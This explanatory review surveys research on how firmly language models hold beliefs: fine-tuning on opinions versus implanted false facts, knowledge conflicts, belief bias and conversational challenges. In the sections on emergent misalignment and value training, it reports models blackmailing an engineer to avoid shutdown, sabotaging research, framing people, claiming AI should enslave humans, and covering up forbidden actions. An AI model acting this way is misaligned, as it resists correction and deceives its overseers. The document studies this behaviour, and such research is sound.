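*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, a study from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, comes closest to comparing trained opinions with trained facts. Models trained on liberal or conservative conversations shifted most on direct political questions and less on questions about their broader worldview, though the training also affected a separate task that measures gender bias. In another part of the study, training on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed models' sentiment on questions directly about these subjects, but not on loosely related questions or in later tasks.

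The study concludes that stated preferences carry over to a model's actions more readily than beliefs implanted as facts. This would be surprising if opinions were only superficial. But the study's two parts differed in format and subject as well as in the kind of claim, and the format alone may explain much of the difference.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found evidence of this when it taught models about Claude's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) presented the same material either as documents or as chats. Documents produced better factual recall, but the difference was less clear on open-ended questions about values. They suggest that models learn most of their facts from documents during pretraining and learn how to use them from chats. If so, conversations about factory farming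 might have affected the later tasks too.

Slocum and colleagues' models did use implanted facts, for example by setting a smart oven to 450°F. An oven temperature determines what number a programmer should enter. A fact about factory farming does not settle what anyone should do, so a model could accept that chickens live in terrible conditions and still write a chicken recipe when a user asks for one. To separate the effects of training format and content, an experimenter could put political opinions into magazine articles and facts about farming into conversations, then test the trained models on the same tasks.

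### Why the training amounts are not comparable

Chen and colleagues' 100 answers contain far less text than the thousands of documents Slocum and colleagues used. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 to keep its answers under 100 words, so 100 answers with their questions come to perhaps 15,000 tokens, or 45,000 over the three passes they used for Llama 2. Two thousand of Slocum and colleagues' documents come to about 1 million tokens.

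Yet the two kinds of training may have had very different distances to cover. Suppose that training has to raise the probability of an answer from *p* to 0.8. In log-odds, the required change is

ln(0.8 / 0.2) − ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

If a model already opposes a plastics ban 30% of the time, getting it to do so 80% of the time means raising the log-odds by 2.2. If it gives a cup rising a probability of 0.0001, reaching 80% takes an increase of 10.6, almost five times as much. The opinion would then be easier to change even if the model had no general resistance to changes in everyday beliefs.

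The researchers also defined success differently. Chen and colleagues needed the model's replies to lean one way, whatever those replies said. Slocum and colleagues needed the model to assert a particular claim and work out its consequences. A model that has learned one general tendency can sound conservative on many subjects, but it can't infer from such a tendency that cakes need a 450°F oven.

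An experiment by Graham and colleagues suggests that false facts can also have a broad effect after very few examples. They trained GPT-4.1 on 100 answers that gave pseudoscientific advice about food safety. A judge then scored how credulous the model was about other subjects. The model's score rose from 0.10 to 0.98 on health, from 0.06 to 0.96 on science and from 0.10 to 0.97 on the weather. These changes are larger than those from training on the economics answers, although the scales differ.

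The 100 examples probably taught the model to sound like a wellness guru on any subject, and also reduced some of its ability. Its score also rose by 0.59 on control questions that should have been unaffected, and its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 16.2 percentage points. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the examples overturned the model's knowledge of the weather, but it does show that a small number of training examples can change a model's answers on more than matters of opinion.

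A fair comparison would need to use the same format, the same number of training passes and equally implausible denials for both kinds of claim. It would also need to test specific claims of both kinds, such as whether the model now rejects a particular tax and whether it now expects a particular cup to rise.

### Emergent misalignment

Narrow training can also change a model's apparent values. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding answers that contained security flaws the user wasn't told about. On questions unrelated to code, the model then sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, and it gave dangerous advice. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions. Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment.

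When the training examples had users ask for insecure code for a computer security class, the model learned to write the code without the broader change, so the flaws alone were not enough to produce it. The change seems to have depended on what the examples implied about the assistant. Writing insecure code for a class is helpful, whereas slipping the same code to someone who wanted working software is sabotage.

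Graham and colleagues summarise later work that reproduced the effect with bad medical advice and with examples of models cheating at tasks. Some of these studies found that internal features corresponding to a persona, or character, helped cause the bad behaviour. Others found that adopting a generally bad character is an easier solution for the model than behaving badly in only one area.

Learning the narrow task does not have to cause the broader change. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* describes a method that stops a model from using chosen internal concepts during training. The method made misaligned answers ten times rarer without making the model worse at the narrow task.

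The change also affects some questions more than others. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. Some attitudes may therefore be more vulnerable than others from the start. It would be useful to know whether the same measurements could predict which everyday beliefs and theories are vulnerable to false documents.

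Leftover traces of the training material can also be mistaken for a new outlook. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models' activity on the first few tokens of random text before and after narrow fine-tuning. Adding the difference back to a model made it write text resembling the fine-tuning data. This happened with models trained on false facts as well as with misaligned ones. Such models might bring up their training material almost anywhere, which could look like a broad change in outlook.

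### Beliefs about right and wrong

A misaligned model might have come to believe that harming people is acceptable, or it might be playing a character who does not care. Kutasov and colleagues give an example that fits the second description better, though it does not come from emergent misalignment. In a fictional scenario, a Claude model learned that an engineer planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Models that chose blackmail often reasoned about it first. One still knew enough about ordinary morality to note that its plan "could be considered blackmail" and to call the situation an ethical grey area, but it went ahead because the stakes were high.

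Researchers could test a misaligned model more systematically by asking it about other people. If it still predicted that a victim would feel betrayed and that most people would condemn blackmail, its folk psychology and its knowledge of moral opinion would have survived the training. Asking whether someone else's blackmail was wrong would come closer to testing the model's own moral belief, although a model playing a villain might give an answer that doesn't match that belief.

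Everyday factual knowledge seems mostly to survive training on opinions, but the evidence is thin. All of Graham and colleagues' models except the one trained on pseudoscience scored within 1 percentage point of the original on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. These problems assume some everyday knowledge, for example that a farmer who eats three eggs cannot sell them. But a model could still solve such problems and make odd claims about what happens to dropped eggs. EWoK's paired sentences, which test basic physical and social knowledge, would be a better check.

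### When value training stays narrow

Training on 100 examples can make a model reactionary, but Kutasov and colleagues found that whether a large number of good examples makes a model reliably good depends heavily on what those examples contain. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in three fictional scenarios meant to induce it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, then trained it on various materials.

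| Training material | Tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI resists temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI also explains its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More scenarios of the same kind, with explanations | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

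Training on about 10,000 examples of the right behaviour in situations very like the test barely helped. Training on conversations in which the model gave advice worked much better with a tenth of the tokens, although in those conversations the user faced the dilemma. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader assessment of its behaviour. By contrast, the released model Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included scenarios resembling the tests, almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

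Training a model on code with hidden flaws affects its whole character, while training it on examples of resisting temptation does not. This may be because the two kinds of example carry different amounts of information about the assistant. Suppose a decent assistant would hide a flaw in 1% of cases and a malicious one in 50%. A single hidden flaw then multiplies the odds that the assistant is malicious by 50. If a decent assistant resists a temptation 99% of the time and a malicious but careful one 80%, seeing it resist multiplies the odds that it is decent by only about 1.2. These numbers are invented, and training a network is not the same as weighing evidence. But the idea would also explain why adding the assistant's reasons helped so much, because they reveal more about its character than the refusal does.

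*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) points to similar limits. It reports that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts, and that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

Training on documents about values has had mixed success. Kutasov and colleagues reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% by training on documents about Claude's constitution together with stories about admirable AIs. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models could learn different values from identical fine-tuning if they had first trained on documents describing different values. However, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that documents about misaligned AIs affected behaviour mainly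 in situations like those in the documents. The effect tended to disappear after the model trained to reason, and documents about well-behaved AIs gave similar results in realistic tests.

Values can therefore be hard to change in a lasting, general way even when a few examples change a model's answers. An experiment that measured only how many examples it takes to first change an answer would not detect this.

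### A changed opinion or a changed role

Companies train their assistants to be even-handed about politics, so an assistant's neutral answer may reflect a rule about how to talk rather than an undecided belief. A little fine-tuning could weaken the rule, and the model would then express opinions it had already absorbed from its pretraining text. In that case, the experiment would have revealed an existing opinion rather than changed it. This explanation fits Terry's suggestion that the sports examples taught the models to express opinions, and it may explain why many unedited models still lean left when a test requires them to choose.

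Chen and colleagues' test may have encouraged models to pick a side. The prompt they list for generating replies asked for an answer with "a distinct political ideology", although it allowed a neutral perspective as well as a left or right one. A model without a firm position could still pick a side when asked this way, and a small amount of training may be enough to determine which side. However, they also found similar shifts outside their own questions, on the 62 questions of the Political Compass, a separate test written by people.

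An opinion on a question with no agreed answer is also easier to reverse because few other beliefs depend on it. A model can start opposing a plastics ban just by giving more weight to convenience, as many people in its training text do, without changing any belief about how long plastic lasts or what it does to turtles. It could not deny the inverse-square law and keep the rest of physics. In Quine's terms, the opinion would be less entrenched because of its few connections to other beliefs, not because opinions form a separate layer.

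Several results suggest that training changed the models' personas. The political shift weakened when Graham and colleagues rewrote the economics answers in the usual style of an AI assistant without changing their content. In the food-safety experiment, they trained another model on accurate advice written in the voice of a wellness magazine, and the model's credulity score still rose by 0.49 on health and 0.21 on science. A model trained to discuss classical music like a snobbish professor became more conservative about transgender people and more left-wing about the environment, a mixture that fits a personality better than a political doctrine.

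In Kutasov and colleagues' work, values also depend on the character. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in a fictional scenario was not named Claude. Models trained on the constitution also gave different answers when asked what they thought than when asked what Claude thought. A value that disappears when the name changes seems to belong more to the character than to the model.

If belief is judged by behaviour, a model that plays the same character in every conversation, and acts accordingly, would still have the new opinion. The effect on gender bias in *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* suggests that training on political conversations can change a model's behaviour this broadly. An experimenter could adapt Slocum and colleagues' first-principles challenge by telling a politically fine-tuned model that its training examples were one-sided and checking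 whether it keeps its new opinions.

Playing roles could even produce layers of belief like those in people without any belief being protected. Conservatives and socialists in novels and newspapers disagree about taxes, but all of them expect a dropped cup to fall. A model that switches from one character to another would change its opinions and keep its everyday beliefs, because the characters share them. Theories would be harder to change than opinions but easier than everyday beliefs. Terry describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained a model to give 19th-century names for birds, and it began to act as though it lived in that century. Such a model might well believe in the ether, but it would still expect a dropped cup to fall, as people did then.

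Opinions may seem easy to change because the training text comes from a variety of people. To test this, an experimenter could ask an unedited model the same questions in the voices of many characters, then fine-tune it against each answer. The characters would nearly all agree on some opinions, such as that torturing children for fun is wrong, but disagree on some everyday beliefs, such as that going out with wet hair causes colds. The explanation would hold if agreement among the characters predicted how much the model resisted fine-tuning, and the kind of belief added nothing to the prediction.

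## Tests of which belief a model gives up when evidence conflicts

Someone who hears of a tadpole living on dry land could conclude that tadpoles don't live in water, or suspect that the observer mistook a small frog for a tadpole. Both explain the report, and the choice is some evidence of which belief the person holds more firmly. Researchers can give a language model the same choice without changing its weights. In *Epistemology of Language Models*, Kim and Thorne (2024) did this with 1,709 general facts to test whether models are less likely to give up beliefs at the centre of Quine's web of belief.

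### One amphibian in three tasks

Kim and Thorne took their facts from WorldTree, a collection of one-sentence facts used to explain answers to school science questions. For each fact, GPT-3.5 wrote a contrary observation and several explanations of it. The researchers kept a flat denial of the fact and one explanation based on another cause, such as unusual conditions or a careless observer. They did not check whether that explanation was scientifically sound.

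One of the facts is that young amphibians live in water, and the contrary observation is of a young amphibian living on land. The models met such pairs in three tasks:

- Abduction asks for the best explanation. Either young amphibians do not live in water, or something such as food or shelter on land may affect where they live.
- Revision asks which statement is more likely to need revising. One is the general fact, and the other is that no unusual predators or competitors are driving young amphibians onto land.
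- Argument generation presents the fact as a hypothesis, adds the observation, and asks for a conclusion. The model might reply that the observer misidentified the animal.

The table shows how often each model blamed something peripheral instead of giving up the general fact, as a percentage of items.

| Model | Revision | Abduction | Argument generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 Base | 81.3 | 61.0 | 6.0 |
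| Flan-T5 Large | 48.9 | 66.2 | 12.5 |
| Flan-T5 XL | 34.2 | 81.0 | 10.5 |
| Flan-T5 XXL | 7.1 | 83.1 | 9.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 47.6 | 62.1 | 51.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 42.8 | 64.3 | 38.4 |
| Phi-2 | 62.0 | 90.9 | 17.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.2 | 83.7 | 15.0 |
| GPT-4 | 15.6 | 79.5 | 32.5 |

The abduction and revision tasks pose nearly the same choice. A model that explains the conflict by unusual conditions should give up the statement that there were none, so a consistent model would keep a given fact in both tasks or in neither. GPT-4's scores imply that for at least 64% of the facts (79.5 + 84.4 − 100), it kept the fact in abduction but not in revision. Larger Flan-T5 models kept facts more often in abduction and less often in revision than smaller ones did.

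### What the three tasks measure

Much of the difference probably comes from the options. In abduction, the option that denies the fact is a bad explanation because it generalizes from one animal to all young amphibians, so a model could reject it even if it would readily give up the fact. In revision, the model chooses between revising the fact and revising a claim about predators that nobody had made. Adding one word would make the fact fit the evidence ("most young amphibians live in water"), and choosing to revise it may mean no more than that.

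Some of the observations are also true. One item pairs the general fact that metals are usually solid at room temperature with the observation that mercury is liquid at that temperature. These do not conflict, but a model gets credit for answering that impurities changed the melting point.

The scores for written arguments are even harder to interpret. Kim and Thorne counted an answer as protecting the fact unless it denied the fact completely. Their examples of protection include a GPT model's reply that "monkeys can lay eggs", when the fact to be protected was that monkeys bear live young. Around half of the Flan-T5 models' answers were nonsensical or ambiguous.

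Kim and Thorne make a more informative comparison within the dataset, between 125 items in which the peripheral option questioned the observation itself and 125 in which it blamed outside conditions. Models kept the general fact less often when this meant doubting the observation, although on Quine's view a single odd observation should be among the easiest things to give up. GPT-4, for example, revised the belief that the kidney is in the abdomen rather than the statement that the observer had made no mistake. Kim and Thorne suggest that models are not used to denying statements in the prompt. If so, the revision task measures deference to the user as well as the strength of the belief.

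### Ten people and a small fine-tuning experiment

Ten people also took part, five on abduction and five on revision, with 100 items each. In abduction, all five protected the general fact more than half the time, and two did so on over 95 items. In revision, only three protected it more than half the time, but the other two did so more often than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This suggests that people hold on to general facts better than those models, but ten people are too few to say by how much. Two of the five people doing revision mostly gave up the fact, which also suggests that the question was confusing.

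The people and GPT-4 scored similarly on abduction but did not agree much on individual items. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.12 on abduction and 0.01 on revision. (Kappa tends to be low when both sides nearly always choose the same option, as some of them did in abduction.)

Kim and Thorne then tested whether general facts are harder to change through training. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on denials of particular facts from FEVEROUS, a collection of claims for checking against Wikipedia, and on denials of their own general facts. They measured success as the share of the original sentences that the model then labelled false. The final success rates were similar, but in the early passes through the data, success rose faster for the general facts. In a third version, they trained the model only on the contrary observations, such as one amphibian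 living on land, and after five passes it still mostly labelled the general facts true. Kim and Thorne do not take this as evidence that general facts are protected from revision, because models often fail to infer the consequences of what they have just learned.

The result is weak evidence against the idea that general facts are specially protected. Gupta and colleagues found that GPT-2 is poor at judging whether statements are true. Kim and Thorne also don't report testing the model on unrelated true sentences, so it may partly have learned to answer "false" to everything. They didn't match the two sets of denials for prior plausibility, which predicts much of the difficulty in Slocum and colleagues' experiments.

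### School science mixed with common sense

Kim and Thorne put both everyday and theoretical beliefs in the "core", which is the biggest problem for comparing the two. Their facts include that sunlight produces heat and that tadpoles live in water, but also that electrons have the least mass in an atom. They sorted the facts into 43 categories, such as habitats, vehicles, magnetism and chemical charge, but don't report scores for each category. Someone could sort the 1,709 facts into everyday and theoretical ones and compare the scores without writing any new items.

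Calling every general fact "core" also departs from Quine, who considered a belief central if many others depend on it. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) points out that a belief can be highly certain yet peripheral. We are about as certain that monkeys bear live young as we are of anything in zoology, but finding a monkey that laid eggs would not change our beliefs about physics or most of everyday life.

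All nine models date from 2022 or 2023, and nobody seems to have repeated the three tasks on newer ones. The closest recent test, *DERELAB* (2026), examines conclusions that follow from rules with exceptions, as when someone infers that a bird can fly and then learns that it is a penguin. When new information undermined such a conclusion, GPT-5.1 correctly changed its answer from yes to no only 3.5% of the time, whereas GPT-4 gave up general facts too readily. However, GPT-5.1's conclusions came from the prompt, not from pretraining. Its bias was also much smaller for properties that pass from a category to its members, so the result depends heavily on the type of inference.

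### Reasoning from false premises

A researcher can also state a false premise and ask what follows from it. In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) gave people and models sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then...". The logical ending is that seas are smaller than puddles, and the believable one is that seas are bigger. Both people and models usually chose the logical ending, and the content of the sentences made no significant difference to their accuracy.

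The believability of the conclusion did make a difference in harder problems. One example is the argument that all students read, some people who read also write essays, and so some students write essays. The conclusion is true but does not follow, since the readers who write essays might all be non-students. People and models often accepted such arguments, but were less likely to accept one of the same form with an unbelievable conclusion, such as that some students are professors. Psychologists call this a content effect, or belief bias.

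Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, measured it with 1,280 arguments about categories such as labradors, dogs and canines. If *A* is a model's accuracy on one type of argument, the content effect is

½ [(*A*(valid, plausible) − *A*(valid, implausible)) + (*A*(invalid, implausible) − *A*(invalid, plausible))]

where "plausible" means that the conclusion is true in the real world. Answering immediately, Qwen2.5-32B scored 100%, 60.9%, 98.0% and 67.5% on the four types, in the order of the formula. Its content effect was therefore the average of 39.1 and 30.5 points, or 0.348. Reasoning step by step cut this to 0.096. In the newer Qwen3-14B, the effect fell from 0.213 to 0.014.

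Inside these models, the direction that separates "valid" from "invalid" closely resembles the one that separates "true" from "false". Adding the true/false direction to a model's activations could change whether it judged an argument valid. So a model that answers immediately seems to judge partly whether the conclusion is true, not just whether it follows from the premises.

The strongest models now show little belief bias. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested 14 models on 160 arguments and compared accuracy where logic and belief agree with accuracy where they conflict. The gap was as large as 46.9 percentage points in a weak model but under 2 points in the best ones. The larger figure is probably inflated, because half of the arguments use nonsense words and the measure groups nonsense conclusions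 with unbelievable ones. Based on the published totals, a model that rejected every argument would score 78% where logic and belief agree and 26% where they conflict, an apparent belief bias of 52 points. The same model would score 0 on Bertolazzi and colleagues' measure. Small models still seem to have the problem, since *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reports a high content effect in Qwen 3 4B.

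A content effect is a poor measure of how entrenched a belief is. It almost disappears when a model reasons before answering, although reasoning presumably does not weaken the belief that dogs are not cats. Like the delays that Shtulman and Valcarcel measured in people, it reflects interference more than belief. The problems also use mostly everyday content, so they do not compare everyday beliefs with theoretical ones, though premises such as "if electrons are heavier than protons" would be easy to add.

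### Documents that contradict what a model knows

A false document challenges a belief more strongly than a premise does, because it presents the claim as true. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) asked six models 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. With each question, they supplied a document in which they had changed the answer by varying amounts. GPT-4o adopted the document's false answer in 61% of cases where its own answer was right, compared with 31% for Claude Opus.

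The more a document's answer had been changed, the less likely models were to repeat it. Without a document, GPT-4o gave the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, a psychiatric drug, as 20 mg, though the correct figure was 30 mg. It answered 45 mg when a document gave that figure, but 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg. Models also repeated altered names less often when the change was comical, such as "Bob Green" to "Blob Lawnface", than when it was slight, such as "Bob Green" to "Rob Greene".

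For each 10-point rise in the probability a model assigned to its own answer, it followed the document 1 to 4.5 percentage points less often, depending on the subject. This seems to contradict Ge and colleagues' result for weight editing, though the implausibility of the new claim could again be the real cause. GPT-4 also followed documents less often when the prompt invited it to use its own judgment.

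In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) varied the instructions while keeping the underlying knowledge the same. Suppose a model believes that debris from an asteroid impact carved the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. A plausible contradictory passage attributes the grooves to the gravity of Mars, and an implausible one attributes them to a dance party. When they told GPT-5.2 to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge, its accuracy was 89.2% with a passage that agreed with it, 71.8% with an implausible contradiction and 33.7% with a plausible one. Some of that last drop may be sensible, because the plausible passages gave answers that are also acceptable in the original datasets. When they told GPT-5.2 to rely on the passage alone, its accuracy was about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with ones that agreed with it. Under this instruction, models showed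 no strong preference for plausible contradictions over implausible ones.

### Strangeness and subject matter

On this evidence, resistance grows as a claim departs further from what a model learned in training, at least when the model is allowed to use that knowledge. This pattern also holds for newer models. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, gave false documents to five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, and asked them to do realistic tasks such as drafting a leaflet. The models nearly always pointed out the conflict with their training when the documents were least plausible, but did so only about a quarter of the time when the documents were most plausible.

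The same study comes closest to comparing everyday with specialised content. In its multiple-choice test, Luo and colleagues used only questions that all five models could answer correctly without a document. Some came from university-level psychology, economics and health, and others from *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that includes passages contradicting common sense or widely accepted facts, such as one stating that wood is magnetic (*aiXamine*, 2025). The models accepted false claims about psychology most often and FaithEval's claims least often. *HalluLens* (2025) similarly describes models falling back on common sense when FaithEval's passages contradict it.

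This result would be expected if models held everyday beliefs more firmly, but also if only the plausibility of the false claim mattered. Luo and colleagues deliberately built their psychology documents around the most plausible wrong answer, whereas the claim that wood is magnetic is obviously false. The documents also differ in style, and FaithEval's passages contradict some school science as well as common sense. A fair test would compare the claim about wood with an equally absurd claim about psychology, or a subtle error about conditioning with an equally subtle one about cups.

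### Accepting a premise for the sake of argument

A person can assume something for the purpose of an exercise without changing their beliefs. For example, a mathematician can prove that the square root of 2 is not a fraction by assuming that it is one and deriving a contradiction. Unlike an assumption, a belief also guides what a person does after the exercise is over.

The same applies to a model. If a prompt says to suppose that dropped cups rise, and the model answers that Ann's cup hits the ceiling, the model has followed an instruction. If it answers that the cup hits the floor, it has made a reasoning mistake rather than defended a belief. High rates of agreement with a document can be equally uninformative about belief. In a baseline condition of *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), eight models followed a false document 95 to 99% of the time and never gave the correct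 answer. Models can also restate information they think is false with little loss of accuracy. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) reports that models' summaries of false data scored 0.05 points lower, on a five-point scale, than their summaries of true data, although the difference was three to four times as large when another AI judge scored them.

Models do not always keep an assumption separate from what they know. *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge* (2024) found that models struggled with texts in which a statement was only hypothetical. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) reports that models sometimes ignore a false premise and answer from memory, and sometimes apply the premise where it is irrelevant. The second error could look like a new belief, but a model that applies a premise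 too widely may still reject it when asked directly.

Sun and colleagues' instruction to answer from the model's own knowledge is therefore a better test of belief than an instruction to follow the passage. If a false claim still affects the answer, the model is not just following instructions, though it may only have failed to ignore a distraction. An experimenter could ask a model to reason from the premise that cups rise, or from an equally implausible premise about electrons, and then ask in the same conversation what really happens. If the model kept giving the false answer more often for electrons than for cups, that would be evidence that the everyday belief was firmer, but only while the premise was in the prompt.

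## Experiments that argue with models in conversation

In a conversation, a researcher can read the model's reply and try another argument, which a false document doesn't allow. This is closer to how people talk each other out of beliefs, and it lets the researcher count how many arguments a belief survives. Slocum and colleagues used short debates to test claims they had implanted. Other researchers argue with unmodified models about what the models already believe. As with any prompt, the effect of these arguments lasts only until the conversation ends.

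### Five claims that ought to be safe

*Do LLMs have core beliefs?* bases its definition of a core belief partly on the work of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who argued that people do not infer certainties such as "I have hands" from evidence, but rely on them when they judge evidence. The paper defines a core belief as one, true or false, that a person or model will not give up under argument, because the rest of a worldview depends on it. A model counts as believing something if it consistently asserts it, gives relevant reasons for it and draws the right conclusions from it.

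The researchers chose one false claim from each of five subjects: Barcelona is the capital of Spain, the Moon landing was fake, evolution is false, the Earth is flat, and 2 + 2 = 5. They first tested eight models released by October 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In February 2026 they tested eight successors, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro.

Once a model had rejected the claim, the researchers adapted their challenges to its replies. They appealed to trust and friendship, questioned whether a system trained on text can know anything, used the model's small concessions against it, and criticised how it argued. They offered no evidence about Spain or the Moon. The test therefore measures something different from Kim and Thorne's, in which a single contrary observation gave the model a reason to doubt a fact.

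Appeals to trust were enough to make all eight older models give in, usually within three to eight turns. Four of the newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro) resisted those appeals, responding that trust does not override accuracy. They gave in only after the researchers argued that a model cannot check its own training and, where that was not enough, attacked its style of argument.

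The models kept their original answers for the shortest time on the fact about Barcelona and the longest on arithmetic. They kept them longer on the shape of the Earth than on the Moon landing or the capital of Spain. The study does not report where evolution ranked.

Simple arithmetic is the closest of the five to an everyday belief, and Spelke counts number as part of core knowledge. The shape of the Earth is an established theory that contradicts how the ground looks, while the capital of Spain is a particular fact. The order of the results is consistent with layers of belief in which everyday beliefs are the firmest. But with only one claim per subject, the study cannot separate the effect of the subject from that of the claim, a limitation acknowledged in its revised version. Plausibility could also explain the order. Barcelona is a large, famous Spanish city, so naming it as the capital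 is an easy mistake, whereas hardly anyone thinks that 2 + 2 = 5. None of the five claims is about how objects behave or why people act.

The rule for counting a failure was strict. The researchers ran up to five conversations for each model and claim, and recorded a failure if the model gave in once. If a model had a 10% chance of giving in each time, and the conversations were independent, the chance of at least one failure would be

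1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

The experiments used a setting that makes a model's replies nearly repeatable, so the conversations were probably not independent. The results still show that a model can give in, but they provide little evidence of how often it does.

Suspending judgment also counted as giving in, even if the model never endorsed the false claim. This seems harsh, because the newer models were responding to sceptical arguments that philosophers have struggled to answer for centuries. David Hume could not refute such arguments either, but he found that they seemed ridiculous after dinner and a game of backgammon. The study included no human participants, so it provides no evidence for its assumption that people would hold out longer.

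A practical task would be a better test of whether the model had given up the belief. A model that has agreed to suspend judgment about 2 + 2 could still add up a restaurant bill correctly. GPT-4o did more than agree that the Earth is flat, as it also explained how ships would disappear and the sun would move. But the revised study acknowledges that a model could write the same explanation while only supposing that the Earth is flat.

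### A belief's place among other beliefs

If core beliefs are the ones that support a worldview, it would help to measure how a belief fits with the others. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) proposes a way to do this. Its example is a model that assigns the same probability to Paris being in France as to Oslo being in Norway, but also assigns some probability to Oslo being in Sweden. The model's belief about Oslo is more fragile than its belief about Paris.

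Their measure builds on work by the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb. To find the stability of a belief *P*, they take every other claim that the model does not reject, including claims on which it is undecided. They then estimate how probable *P* would be if each of those claims were true:

stability of *P* = (number of claims *x* for which *p*(*P* | *x*) > *t*) / (number of claims *x*)

Here *p*(*P* | *x*) is the probability of *P* given *x*, and *t* is the threshold above which the model counts as believing something. Suppose there are five other claims, the threshold is 0.5, and the probabilities of *P* given each claim are 0.95, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3. Four of the five exceed the threshold, so the stability of *P* is 0.8. *P* would be unstable under Leitgeb's stricter idea, because one claim is enough to bring its probability below the threshold.

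Dies and colleagues estimated these probabilities from the models' internal activity. They trained a truth probe to classify statements as "true", "false" or "neither", with "neither" for statements about invented things, such as a city called Norminsk. The threshold was the lowest probability of "true" among the statements that the probe classed as true. For the conditional probabilities, they trained a second probe on sentences of the form "Given *x*, *P*". They gave each sentence the label of *P*, or "neither" if *x* was false.

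They tested 12 models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, on the locations of cities, the uses of drugs and the meanings of words. The median of the models' average stability was 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for drugs and 0.74 for words. For a typical model, a belief's probability predicted between 39% and 47% of the variation in its stability. After allowing for probability, the same beliefs also tended to be unusually stable or fragile in different models. The correlations between pairs of models were positive in 99% of cases, but the medians were modest, at 0.23 to 0.31.

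The next test was whether stability predicts what happens in a conversation. Dies and colleagues paired beliefs that had similar probabilities and compared the more stable one with the less stable one. They asked the model whether each statement was true, then challenged it three times by expressing mild doubt and asking it to check again. If *u*₀ is the probability of the model's first answer at the start, and *u*₁, *u*₂ and *u*₃ are the probabilities of that same answer after each challenge, then

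movement = (|*u*₁ − *u*₀| + |*u*₂ − *u*₁| + |*u*₃ − *u*₂|) / 3

For example, if the probability goes from 0.95 to 0.85, up to 0.90 and down to 0.80, the movement is 0.083.

The less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject (83.3%). If the combinations were independent fair coin tosses, 30 or more would land this way about once in 29,000 tries, but they are not independent, because the models judged statements from the same collections and several models come from the same family. The effect was small, with a median difference in movement of 0.011 to 0.026 depending on the subject, or 1 to 3 percentage points per challenge. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was entirely above zero in 11 combinations and entirely below it in one. The formula counts movement in either direction, so a belief that becomes firmer under challenge also counts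 as moving.

Even so, the result bears directly on whether models have strata, which would have to resist change more than their plausibility predicts. If only a belief's own probability mattered, beliefs matched on it should have moved equally on average, but their relations to other claims also made some difference. Everyday beliefs could therefore be firmer as a class without a special layer protecting them, because few of a model's other beliefs count against them.

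As in Quine's account, a belief's place among other beliefs matters, but a stable belief need not be at the centre of his web. The belief that honey sticks to the fingers could score a perfect 1 for stability even though almost nothing depends on it, because no other accepted claim makes it less likely. Conservation of energy supports much of physics but might score lower if the model also half accepted some claims about perpetual motion machines.

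The measure may also pick up how easily extra words disturb the probe's ratings, rather than how beliefs are related. Most of the claims it pairs have nothing to do with each other, and some are nonsense. If a model processes "Given that Norminsk is in Jamoates, Surat is in India", for example, the rating of the claim about Surat may fall simply because of the added words. A belief that is easily disturbed in this way might also change more in conversation, however it relates to other beliefs. The estimates were also not quite consistent with each other. At most 0.21% of the pairs satisfied the rules of probability exactly, although the typical correction needed was only 1.5 to 6.2 percentage points. A second way of estimating stability ranked beliefs similarly but put most of the scores near 1, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the scores themselves.

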